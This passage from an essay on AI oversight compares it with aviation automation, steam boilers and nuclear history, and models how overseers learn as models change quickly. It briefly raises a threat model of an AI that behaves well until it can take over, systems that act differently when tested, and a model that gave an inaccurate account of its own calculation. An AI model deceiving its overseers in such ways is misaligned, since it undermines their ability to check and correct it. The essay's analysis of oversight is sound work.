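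Airline policy can make the problem worse. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes an audience member at an industry discussion who said that companies expect pilots to rescue a malfunctioning aircraft by hand, but normally require them to use automation from take-off until a few minutes before landing. The 2013 review found that trainers shared this concern, and it recommended giving pilots opportunities to fly by hand. Flying by hand on a calm day would maintain handling skills, but the Air France crew also needed practice at working out what had gone wrong.

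### The 737 MAX

Unlike the Air France pilots, who had lost automation they knew about, pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX faced a function that Boeing had not told them about. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at high nose angles. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. In the final design, MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two nose-angle sensors at a time. With the FAA's approval, Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual because it expected the software to activate rarely and assumed crews would respond to a malfunction with an existing procedure.

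On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX more than 20 times after it left Jakarta. The crew fought it until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The same aircraft had malfunctioned in the same way the day before, but that crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had cut electrical power to the tail's motor and landed safely. They did not fully describe the problem in their report, so the next crew did not learn how to deal with it.

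Boeing then told airlines how to respond, but this did not prevent a second crash, which killed all 157 people aboard an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The crew faced the same malfunction and cut the power as instructed, but they were flying too fast to move the tail by hand. They appear to have restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, act only once per event, and leave pilots enough control to override it. The FAA also required simulator training. This sequence fits LeCun's account of engineers refining a machine after it fails. But it also shows that operators' experience can be of little use when the manufacturer changes the machine without telling them. Pilots could not have learned about MCAS from thousands of hours on older 737s.

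Airbus classes the MAX as a third-generation aircraft because it lacks full fly-by-wire controls with built-in limits. The classification is defensible, but it adds two of the worst recent failures of cockpit automation to the older group's accident record. Counting them in the fourth generation instead would narrow the gap between the two generations' accident rates but not close it.

### One technology, two verdicts

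Olson, in a paper written for the US Air Force's Air Mobility Command, credits automated cockpits with the current high level of safety and blames them for new kinds of failure. Both judgments can be right because they use different measures. The rate of fatal accidents per flight depends on everything that keeps an aircraft safe, including reliable engines, air traffic control, terrain warnings and a second pilot. Sarter and Woods tested whether one pilot could predict what the automation would do.

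Most misunderstandings cause no accident because something else catches them. A pilot surprised at 30,000 feet usually has time to select a simpler mode, but at Bangalore and Strasbourg the aircraft was already close to the ground. A low accident rate is therefore good evidence that the system as a whole works under the conditions it was built for, but weaker evidence that its supervisors understand the machine.

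Woods and Sarter (1997), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, treat automation surprises as a sign of a mismatch between people and machines, which designers can reduce. Airbus did this when it added digits to the A320's vertical-speed display. Much of aviation's success came from such changes, which made the aircraft less dependent on a supervisor who understands everything. As a precedent for AI oversight, glass cockpits are a success in that people and engineers together made an automated system safe, but largely a failure in that years of supervising the system did not teach people to predict what it would do in unfamiliar conditions.

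## Which past cases to count, and what forecast they give

Glass cockpits are hard to classify because they count as a success by one measure and a failure by another. With only about ten past cases on the list, the classification of one can noticeably change the forecast. The forecast also depends on which technologies the list includes and when they are judged.

### Technologies that dropped out

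People who argue from past operators usually pick technologies that are still in use, such as airliners and nuclear plants. But people tend to keep the hazardous technologies they have learned to control and give up the others, so a list of this kind contains too many successes. Statisticians call this survivorship bias. Suppose people master a share s of all hazardous technologies and keep using every one of those, but keep only a share k of the rest. The share of successes among the technologies still in use is then

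s / (s + (1 − s)k).

If people master half of all hazardous technologies and keep using one in five of the rest, 83 percent of the technologies still in use are ones they mastered. Someone who counted only the technologies still in use would put the odds of mastery at five to one, when they are actually even. No list of past cases can include the worst failures, those that kill everyone, because nobody would be left to record them.

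Four technologies that people abandoned or restricted are missing from the usual list, and they failed in different ways:

- Hydrogen airships had a flaw in their design. Their crews could be excellent, and the Graf Zeppelin flew more than a million miles without injuring a passenger. But hydrogen burns, and 36 people died when the Hindenburg caught fire in New Jersey in 1937. Its designers had wanted to use helium, which does not burn, but the United States would not export it.
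- Leaded petrol was only partly a failure of foresight. Workers making the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and public-health experts warned against it the next year, but drivers went on burning it for decades.
- Asbestos causes disease decades after people breathe it in, which hid the scale of the harm. British investigators had documented the danger to factory workers by 1930, but Britain did not ban asbestos completely until 1999.
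- CFCs, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, are the clearest failure of foresight. They replaced toxic and flammable refrigerants from about 1930, when nobody knew they would damage the ozone layer. Chemists worked that out in 1974, and governments agreed in 1987 to limit them.

None of these cases shows trained operators failing to control a machine. Leaded petrol, for example, was harmful however well motorists drove. Adding the four to the list changes the question from whether operators can master a machine to whether a society can keep a technology's harm acceptable. Both questions matter for AI, because oversight includes stopping a system that does unacceptable harm. But on the wider question, a forecaster could reasonably count CFCs as a success, since scientists found the harm and governments acted on it. Technologies also disappear for reasons other than danger. Aeroplanes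 would probably have replaced airships on ocean routes even if airships had been safe.

In *Which Future?*, the scientist Nielsen (2026) points out that the inventors behind asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs all meant to help people. Few people listened to critics because the benefits seemed large and the harms were easy to dispute. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he thinks markets are much better at punishing visible failures, such as air crashes, than harm that takes decades to appear or falls on other people.

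If Nielsen is right, a list of aircraft carriers, airliners and reactors overrepresents technologies whose failures are hard to miss, and people learned largely because they could see those failures. He expects many of the harms of superintelligent AI to stay hidden for a long time. Asbestos might be a better guide to those harms than airliners, although some AI failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, are as obvious as a crash.

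### Steam boilers at different dates

*High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (Leveson, 1994) compares software that controls dangerous machinery with early steam boilers. Leveson outlines the history in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. High-pressure steam transformed industry and transport in the first half of the nineteenth century, but the boilers often exploded. Engineers soon understood how steam behaved in the cylinder, but not how pressure built up in the boiler or how corrosion weakened it, so the safety devices they added did not work. Leveson writes that accident rates fell rapidly only when engineers understood steam generation, well after 1850.

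Data from American steamboats give a less tidy picture. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, calculated how many people died in boiler explosions on the Mississippi and other western rivers for each million miles that passengers and crew travelled. Multiplying their rates by the traffic gives the approximate number of deaths:

| Year | Deaths per million person-miles | Approximate deaths |
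|---|---:|---:|
| 1830 | 1.15 | 115 |
| 1832 | 0.017 | 4 |
| 1838 | 0.47 | 280 |
| 1850 | 0.16 | 255 |
| 1860 | 0.04 | 110 |

The 1830 rate is probably too high, because the traffic figures for 1828 and 1830 are identical even though the fleet had grown by more than a quarter. It would still be the worst in the series after any plausible correction.

The Moselle exploded near Cincinnati in 1838, killing 151 people, six years after an observer might have concluded that crews had mastered the boiler. By 1860 the rate was far below its peak, but about as many people died as in 1830 because traffic had grown almost as fast as the rate had fallen. AI could follow the same pattern. A company that halves its agents' error rate while using them three times as much will have more errors.

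Most of the explosions happened at or near docks. The pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped when the boat did, while the fire kept burning. The water level dropped, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. Around 1850 many boats adopted the "doctor pump", which kept working at the dock. Crews knew that low water was linked to explosions, but not why. One popular theory was that the water split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. In the 1830s a team from the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia disproved it with experiments that included blowing up boilers in a quarry. But the institute's report had a print run of only 500, and the confusion lasted for years.

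This history supports LeCun's confidence in refinement, because boilers became safer through many small improvements while the people running them still believed false theories about them. It also shows that many people can die during such learning. By one estimate, explosions killed 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. The learning could continue only because each explosion destroyed just one boat.

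Regulation helped as well, though not at first. An 1838 law gave inspectors no criteria to apply, and their pay was a $5 fee from the owner of each boat. Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect from this law. A stricter law in 1852 required inspectors to test every boiler each year at one and a half times its working pressure. It also let them license engineers, some of whom had previously served apprenticeships of only three months. Over the next eight years, the explosion rate averaged about 60 percent below the earlier trend.

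Someone counting past cases in 1860 could have listed steamboat boilers as a success. In 1865 the boilers of the Sultana exploded near Memphis, in what is still the deadliest maritime disaster in American history. In 1880, when engineers founded the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), 159 boilers exploded in the United States, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. ASME's *Engineering History* recounts that no state had a legal code for boilers until after a 1905 explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. ASME published its first code in 1915 and now calls the record of equipment built to it "outstanding". ASME is praising its own work, but few people today worry about boilers.

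The operator argument relies on that modern record for boilers. The first decades of high-pressure steam are a better comparison for a forecast about AI over the next 20 years.

### A worked forecast

A simple formula shows how much these choices matter. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the next trial is to succeed after s successes in n trials, if every underlying success rate seemed equally likely at the start. His answer was

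(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real cases. In a hypothetical list of ten technologies still in use, people mastered eight. A critic adds four abandoned technologies as failures. Someone else gives each case half weight because AI differs from the older machines.

| Cases counted | Successes | Failures | Forecast of success with AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
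| Ten technologies still in use | 8 | 2 | 9/12 = 75% |
| The ten plus four abandoned ones | 8 | 6 | 9/16 = 56% |
| The original ten, each as half a case | 4 | 1 | 5/7 = 71% |
| All fourteen, each as half a case | 4 | 3 | 5/9 = 56% |

Adding four cases lowers the forecast by 19 points, but halving the weight of the original ten lowers it by only four. This is because Laplace's formula gives AI oversight a 50 percent chance of success before any cases are counted, and giving the cases less weight only moves the forecast back towards 50 percent.

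Anyone who thinks AI is harder to control than older machines has to include that belief in the starting forecast. With one imaginary success and three imaginary failures, the forecast starts at 25 percent, and adding the original ten cases at half weight raises it to 5/9, or 56 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares would start much lower and give the older cases very little weight, so including or excluding airships would barely change their forecast.

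The underlying success rate could also be well above or below the single figure. With eight successes in ten cases, Laplace's assumptions give a 90 percent chance that the rate is between 53 and 92 percent.

### What the sum hides

Laplace's formula assumes that the cases are independent, and these are not. The engineer Thomas Midgley played a leading part in developing both leaded petrol and CFCs. If those two cases count as a single failure of one industrial culture, the forecast for the longer list rises from 56 to 60 percent. The successes overlap too, since navies and airlines both benefited from better jet engines and from simulators.

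Statisticians can estimate how much information related cases contain. If the average correlation between n cases is ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.3, ten technologies are worth only 2.7. If 80 percent of those are successes, Laplace's formula gives 67 percent. Nobody has measured the correlation between carriers and reactors, so the calculation shows only that a list of ten may contain much less evidence than it seems to.

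The word "success" is even more ambiguous. The calculation counts the Navy's mastery of jets as one success, although thousands of people died in the process. If success means only that humanity could recover from every failure, all fourteen technologies succeeded and the forecast rises to 15/16, or 94 percent. But that figure offers no reassurance about AI, because an exploding boiler, for example, could never have ended humanity.

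Nuclear weapons are a more relevant case, but the same history gives different forecasts depending on the unit of counting and the period being forecast. Counting nuclear weapons as one technology that people have so far survived gives a forecast of 2/3. Counting each of the 81 years since Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a separate success gives a 99 percent chance of getting through the next year without nuclear war. Nielsen asks whether the world can go another 81 years. Under Laplace's assumptions, the chance that the next m trials all succeed after n successes is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which here is 82/163, or about 50 percent.

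### What "nuclear" stands for

Researchers who compare AI with nuclear technology often draw on different precedents. Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the comparison. Some concern physicists' attempts to keep early fission research secret, while others concern power-plant regulation, arms-control treaties or computer security at nuclear facilities. One study she discusses uses the Space Race. Some works examine a historical episode in detail, and others mention one mainly to frame a proposal.

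A forecaster who counts "nuclear" as a single success has chosen one of several outcomes. Soviet spies defeated the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. The Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body, failed, but the later Non-Proliferation Treaty was a relative success. Researchers who study domestic safety regulation tend to be optimistic about what AI can borrow from it.

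Hatz defends the nuclear analogy because many of its uses do not require close similarity. Cold War theories of deterrence provide concepts for describing rivalry over AI. Studies of the international agency that inspects nuclear sites help explain why an identical agency for AI would struggle, since software is harder to monitor than uranium. Radical plans from the 1940s make equally ambitious proposals for AI easier to discuss. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but a comparison can be useful in these ways without showing how likely AI oversight is to succeed.

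Loose comparisons can also contain errors that do little harm to the lesson. Nielsen originally wrote that the Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up in flight because of its square windows, but later added a correction calling this a myth. His point about learning from crashes still holds, because the manufacturer did strengthen the cabin after the accidents. But a forecaster would need accurate details to tell whether crews, designers or investigators had solved the problem.

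### How forecasts about AI have fared

Some AI forecasts based on past trends and base rates are now old enough to check. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Some of the errors were very large. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94 percent by September of that year. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September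 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

An older tournament had similar results. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists made predictions about risks to humanity, and 38 of the questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the progress AI made on four tests, compared with 24.6 percent from the specialists. Both groups, however, overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the total was 0.01 million.

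Todd traces part of his error to his choice of reference class. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, so he often predicted something halfway between the two. The faster trend continued, so a good base rate was available, but he had given too much weight to the older one. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a program that extended current trends, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

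Some forecasts were accurate, and some were too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median prediction for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent and the actual result was 40.7 percent, although forecasters underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 points. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI. AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, overestimated the pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put the real pace at about 65 percent of the scenario's, and later at about 75 percent.

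This record is mostly about capability. Forecasters predicted test scores, sales and mathematical results, which are fairly easy to check. The questions Todd scores do not cover how often people notice an AI agent's mistakes or stop it in time. Forecasters who are wrong about capability can also still be right about its effects. Todd points out that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had little effect on economic output and employment by now.

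In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so asking whoever predicted capability best cannot settle the question. Faster progress could make oversight easier or harder, because it gives overseers better tools for checking an AI system's work but also makes that work harder to check.

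## Whether operators can learn as fast as AI changes

Faster progress in AI leaves overseers less time to learn each system. Aircraft carriers, airliners and reactors changed slowly enough for operators' lessons to stay useful. Barak doubts that AI developers will have the decades that commercial aviation had. How much this matters depends on how quickly people learn, how often the system changes, and how much of their experience still applies after a change.

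### The learning curve

Let r(n) be the share of cases an operator gets wrong after handling n of them. A common model of learning is

r(n) = rₘᵢₙ + (r₀ − rₘᵢₙ) · exp(−n/k).

Here r₀ is the starting error rate, rₘᵢₙ is the lowest rate that practice can reach, and k is the number of cases it takes to close about 63 percent of the gap between them. After 3k cases, practice has closed about 95 percent of the gap. The formula assumes that each new case removes the same small fraction of the errors that practice can still remove, so operators improve fastest at first, when they have the most mistakes left to learn from.

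Romney Duffey and John Saull, who worked on nuclear and aviation safety, fitted a curve of this kind to accident records. According to Duffey's *New Laws of Practice for Learning and Error Correction* (2008), the fit covers some 800 data points from many technologies over about 200 years. Duffey also argues that individuals follow the same curve when they learn to set type, toss balls at a target or write upside down.

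Duffey's method makes it easy for different technologies to appear to follow one learning curve, so their agreement gives optimists only limited reason to expect that AI will follow it too. He measures experience with each technology as a fraction of that technology's own total, and scales its error rate between its own starting and lowest values. Every data set therefore begins at the top of the graph and ends near the bottom, and can differ from the others only in between. A forecaster who is partway along the curve doesn't yet know the lowest rate, and so can't scale the graph. For individuals, Duffey compared his curve with formulas that psychologists had fitted to their measurements, not with the measurements themselves. He writes that the two "align almost exactly", but halfway through practice at memorising syllables, the psychologists' formula predicts that about 40 percent of the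 removable errors remain, while his curve predicts 22 percent.

Individuals' error rates may also level off early. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) cites estimates that novices make at most about twice as many errors as experienced staff, and that error rates fall little after the first six months. It also cites an experiment in which people with more experience searched spreadsheets for mistakes faster but found no more of them. This task is closer to oversight than tossing balls is. If it is typical, a hundredfold fall in a technology's accident rate must come mostly from better equipment, procedures and shared warnings rather than from individual practice.

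Organisations can keep learning after their members have stopped improving. Lapré explains in *Inside the Learning Curve* that researchers usually describe a firm's falling costs with a power curve, which flattens more gradually than an exponential one. Later versions of the model allow for forgetting and learning from other firms.

### Why rare cases slow learning down

Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, derives the exponential learning curve by defining an operator's experience as the set of situations the operator already knows how to handle. The chance of meeting an unfamiliar situation falls exponentially if all situations are equally common, but much more slowly if many are rare. Novikov concludes that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on the learner's environment and secondarily on the learner.

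Suppose an overseer needs to see each kind of case only once to learn it. Ten common kinds make up 90 percent of the work, and 1,000 equally rare kinds make up the rest. After 100 cases, the overseer has almost certainly seen every common kind, and about 9.9 percent of new cases are unfamiliar. That share falls to 9.0 percent after 1,000 cases and 3.7 percent after 10,000. The overseer would feel competent within the first 100 cases and then improve very little for a long time. Serious misbehaviour by an AI system is likely to be among the rare kinds.

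Forgetting limits learning too. In Novikov's model, the operator's skill settles where new learning balances forgetting, so more practice of the same kind doesn't raise it further. But Novikov assumes that conditions and goals stay constant, and leaves out how skill transfers from one situation to another. Both simplifications matter for AI, because developers keep changing the systems and overseers hope that experience with one version will help them with the next.

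### When the system keeps changing

To see how replacing an AI system affects the learning curve, suppose the error rate starts at 10 percent (r₀) and can fall to a minimum of 0.1 percent (rₘᵢₙ), with a learning constant (k) of 1,000 cases. This hundredfold improvement is generous for one person, but less so for an organisation that also improves its tools and procedures. If the system doesn't change, the error rate falls to 3.7 percent after 1,000 cases, 1.4 percent after 2,000 and about 0.1 percent after 10,000.

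Now suppose the developer replaces the system every 1,000 cases, and each replacement makes half of the operators' experience useless. They start the second version with the equivalent of 500 cases and finish it with 1,500. They start the third with 750 and finish with 1,750. Eventually they start every version with the equivalent of 1,000 cases and finish with 2,000. The error rate then jumps to about 3.7 percent at each replacement and falls to about 1.4 percent before the next. However long they continue, it averages 2.4 percent, which is 24 times the rate that operators of an unchanged system would have reached.

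In general, if a share f of experience carries over and each version lasts T cases, operators end up with fT/(1 − f) cases of useful experience just after a replacement and T/(1 − f) just before the next. With T at 1,000 cases, the results are:

| Share of experience that carries over | Error rate just after a replacement | Error rate just before the next |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 3.7% | 1.4% |
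| 80% | 0.28% | 0.17% |
| 90% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

In the example, frequent replacement does almost no harm if 90 percent of operators' experience carries over, so the pace of change alone doesn't determine whether they can keep up. But the example assumes that outdated experience is merely useless, when old habits can also mislead, as senior Navy pilots found when they moved to the S-3 Viking. It also assumes that each version is as easy to oversee as the one before. A new version that makes fewer mistakes could still reduce the total harm, even if overseers caught a smaller share of them.

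### How fast AI is changing

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists retirement dates for the company's Claude models. The earliest retirement dates for current models seem to fall one year after release. If so, Anthropic released five Opus models between February and September 2026, about one every eight weeks. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra followed 75 days later, according to the release tracker endoflife.date.

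Operators don't have to switch to a new model the day it is released. Claude Opus 4.1, dated August 2025, stayed in service for a year, and Claude Haiku 3 for about two years. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Once the model is retired, requests to it fail, and Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose a model they may need for long-running studies.

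An Anthropic customer can expect to work with one version of a model for about a year. Airlines, by contrast, have flown the Airbus A320 since 1988 and still fly updated versions of it. American regulators first licensed nuclear reactors for 40 years and have extended many licences to 60, so an operator can spend a whole career with one design.

However, the learning curve is measured in cases rather than years, and AI can supply cases quickly. Fifty reviewers who each check 20 outputs would see 1,000 cases a day. If they pool what they find, as airlines did through NASA's confidential reporting system, they could learn the common faults of a new version within days. Rare faults would take much longer, and some harms take months to become visible no matter how many people are looking.

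The work that overseers have to check is changing as well. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this change with a "time horizon", which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that an AI agent should complete with a given reliability, such as half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. The leading systems managed tasks of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours by November 2026. Someone who had learned to check an hour's worth of programming may now have to check several days' worth at once.

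AI capabilities can change a lot in a single release. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the estimated time horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the second number literally because its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time.

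A stronger objection is that benchmarks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For tasks on which AI succeeds 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If Naam is right, overseers' everyday work is changing more slowly than METR's trend suggests, but they still have to adjust to new versions just as often.

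Development may also be speeding up. METR studied Anthropic's research from inside the company and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. Outsiders cannot check this closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But if AI shortens the time between versions, human overseers will have fewer cases from which to learn about each one, and they will learn less unless AI speeds up their learning by as much.

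### What a clean record can prove

People trust airliners partly because of their long safety record, but such a record takes an enormous number of trials. If each independent trial has a chance p of failure, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5 percent when p is about 3/n. A higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely, so statisticians treat 3/n as an upper bound on the failure rate with 95 percent confidence.

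A regulator who wants evidence that an AI system causes at most one fatal failure in 16 million uses would need about 48 million trials without a fatal failure. This standard falls between Airbus's fatal-accident rates per flight for third- and fourth-generation airliners. The world's fourth-generation airliners together take more than two years to make 48 million flights. A single fatal failure during the trials would raise the number required to about 76 million.

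A popular chatbot can reach 48 million uses quickly, but a use counts as a trial only if someone can tell whether the system failed. A hospital network that checked 10,000 uses a day would need 13 years to reach that number, and the supplier would probably have retired the model long before then. Strictly, each new version restarts the count. Aviation regulators can approve a new airliner without tens of millions of flights because engineers can test its parts and calculate how a modified wing will behave. AI regulators have much less theory of that kind to use.

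The trials must also resemble later use. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a system that behaves well only until it has a realistic chance of taking over, and a clean record in trials gives little assurance about such a system.

The same bound is more practical for testing overseers. If a manager plants 300 serious errors in an AI system's output and a reviewer catches all of them, the reviewer's miss rate for errors of that kind is probably below 1 percent. At ten planted errors a day, the test takes six working weeks, which is most of the eight weeks between Opus releases in 2026. At that rate, showing a miss rate below 0.1 percent would take more than a year.

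### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that institutions adopt AI slowly wherever errors could cause serious harm, which would give people time to adapt. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used decades-old statistical methods.

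One reason for the delay is that complex models fail in ways that tests miss. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tests were too easy because one of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because companies could safely expand road testing only gradually. They expect regulators to keep enforcing such limits on the pace of development.

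These examples support the claim that cautious institutions wait to adopt AI, but waiting does not by itself give operators time to learn a particular version. A hospital that waits until 2030 will get whichever model is current then, and may have to replace it a year or so later. Users of the old statistical formulas had decades with the same tool. Slow adoption helps overseers most when regulators approve a fixed version and review it again before any substantial change.

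AI companies have adopted AI much faster than hospitals have. If METR is right, AI already does enough of Anthropic's research to speed it up noticeably. An error that Anthropic's overseers miss could affect the models that hospitals adopt years later.

### Skills that carry over

A lawyer who reviews a contract drafted by AI uses knowledge of contracts and of the model's habits, such as the clauses it tends to leave out. The knowledge of contracts applies whichever model wrote the draft, but the knowledge of habits may be out of date after the next release. If most of a reviewer's skill is knowledge of the subject, frequent model replacement could be fairly harmless. Some knowledge of a model's habits may carry over too, as seemed to happen with the 737 pilots who had already flown another glass cockpit.

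*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, raises Bainbridge's problem of deskilling for professional judgment. A lawyer who has spent two years reviewing contracts instead of drafting them may no longer notice what is missing from one. Using AI may therefore erode the skill that best survives a change of model. The article also criticises the European Union's AI Act for assuming a stable relation between the abilities of overseers and those of the machine. The article gives no measurements of how quickly professional judgment fades, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It recommends regular practice without the AI, which would use up some of the time that the AI was supposed to save an employer.

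### Buying time to learn

Organisations can also slow the changes they face. They can keep using an old version of a model until its retirement date while reviewers test the new one on past cases with known answers. An organisation that runs a model on its own computers can keep it for as long as it likes, but it then misses improvements, including safety improvements.

Some proposals from 2026 would also slow developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests that a company with a much stronger new model should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

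Both are meant to allow time for learning, and the invented learning curve gives a rough idea of how much a wait could help. A reviewer who handles 20 cases each working day would see about 860 in 60 days and 1,280 in 90. That would cut the error rate from 10 percent to 4.3 percent after 60 days and 2.9 percent after 90. Getting it down to 0.2 percent would take about 4,600 cases, or 11 months. A large team that shared its findings could get there sooner, but it couldn't learn any faster from a failure that takes a year to appear. The wait would also have to apply to competitors, because on METR's trend the time horizon of a rival's models would grow by a factor of about 1.5 in 60 days and 1.8 in 90.

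## Whether an AI system can be learned as a machine can

More time between releases helps only if overseers can use it to learn how an AI system behaves. AI differs from carriers, airliners and reactors in four ways that could make such learning harder. Nobody wrote out how an AI system works, its abilities have odd gaps, it may behave differently when tested, and the AI systems people use to check it tend to make the same mistakes it does.

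### A design that nobody wrote

A large language model contains billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program repeatedly makes small changes to these numbers to bring the model's output closer to what the developer wants. Nobody chooses an individual number or decides what it should do, so developers know the training procedure in detail but have no blueprint of the result. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* contrasts this with traditional engineering, where experts can trace a mechanical accident to a sheared bolt, while even a model's developers often cannot explain its errors.

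Manheim and Homewood point out that a second review can make up for an inspector's occasional slips, but not for a lack of the understanding needed to recognise a failure. They add that control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system in a desired state, assumes that the system is known and that there is enough feedback.

Some industries use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, adopts them as a long-term aim. But the company says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

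Older machines could be opaque too. The operators at Three Mile Island could not see the water level in the reactor, and steamboat crews ran boilers for decades while believing false theories about them. In both cases, engineers eventually worked out the physics and built better equipment. AI researchers, by contrast, can record every number inside a model as it runs, but they do not know what most of the numbers mean.

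Interpretability researchers are trying to find out whether an AI system can be learned as a machine can, and by 2026 they had partly succeeded. One of their tools is the linear probe. They record a model's internal activity while it reads statements they know to be true or false, then look for a weighted sum of the recorded values that separates the two groups. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested probes on 15 models. After they adjusted the models' answers to remove a bias towards saying yes, both models in a pair accepted 13.3 percent of the false claims on average. The figure fell to 9.1 percent when they used probes on the same models, so the models' internal activity was a somewhat better guide to the truth than their answers.

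The improvement did not carry over well to new material. Gorbett and his colleagues also trained a detector to find false claims that both models had accepted. It ranked a false claim above a true one 82 percent of the time on familiar kinds of claim, but only 64 to 66 percent of the time on unfamiliar datasets. Guessing would score 50 percent. The pressuriser gauge at Three Mile Island was also less reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

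Other researchers trace how a model reaches a particular answer. In 2025 Anthropic found that one of its models added 36 and 59 by estimating the total and, in parallel, working out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one. Tracing the computation for even a short prompt took researchers hours and captured only part of it.

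People can also learn to use things they don't understand, so opacity alone doesn't rule out mastery. Doctors could see what aspirin did to patients, and they prescribed it for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it works. But learning from results requires similar cases to turn out similarly, and they do so less reliably with AI than with aspirin.

### Odd gaps in ability

Test pilots cannot fly an aircraft at every speed, so if it handles well at 200 knots and at 220, they assume it will handle well at 210. Aircraft do have sharp limits, such as the speed at which the wings stall, but engineers can calculate these and mark them on the instruments.

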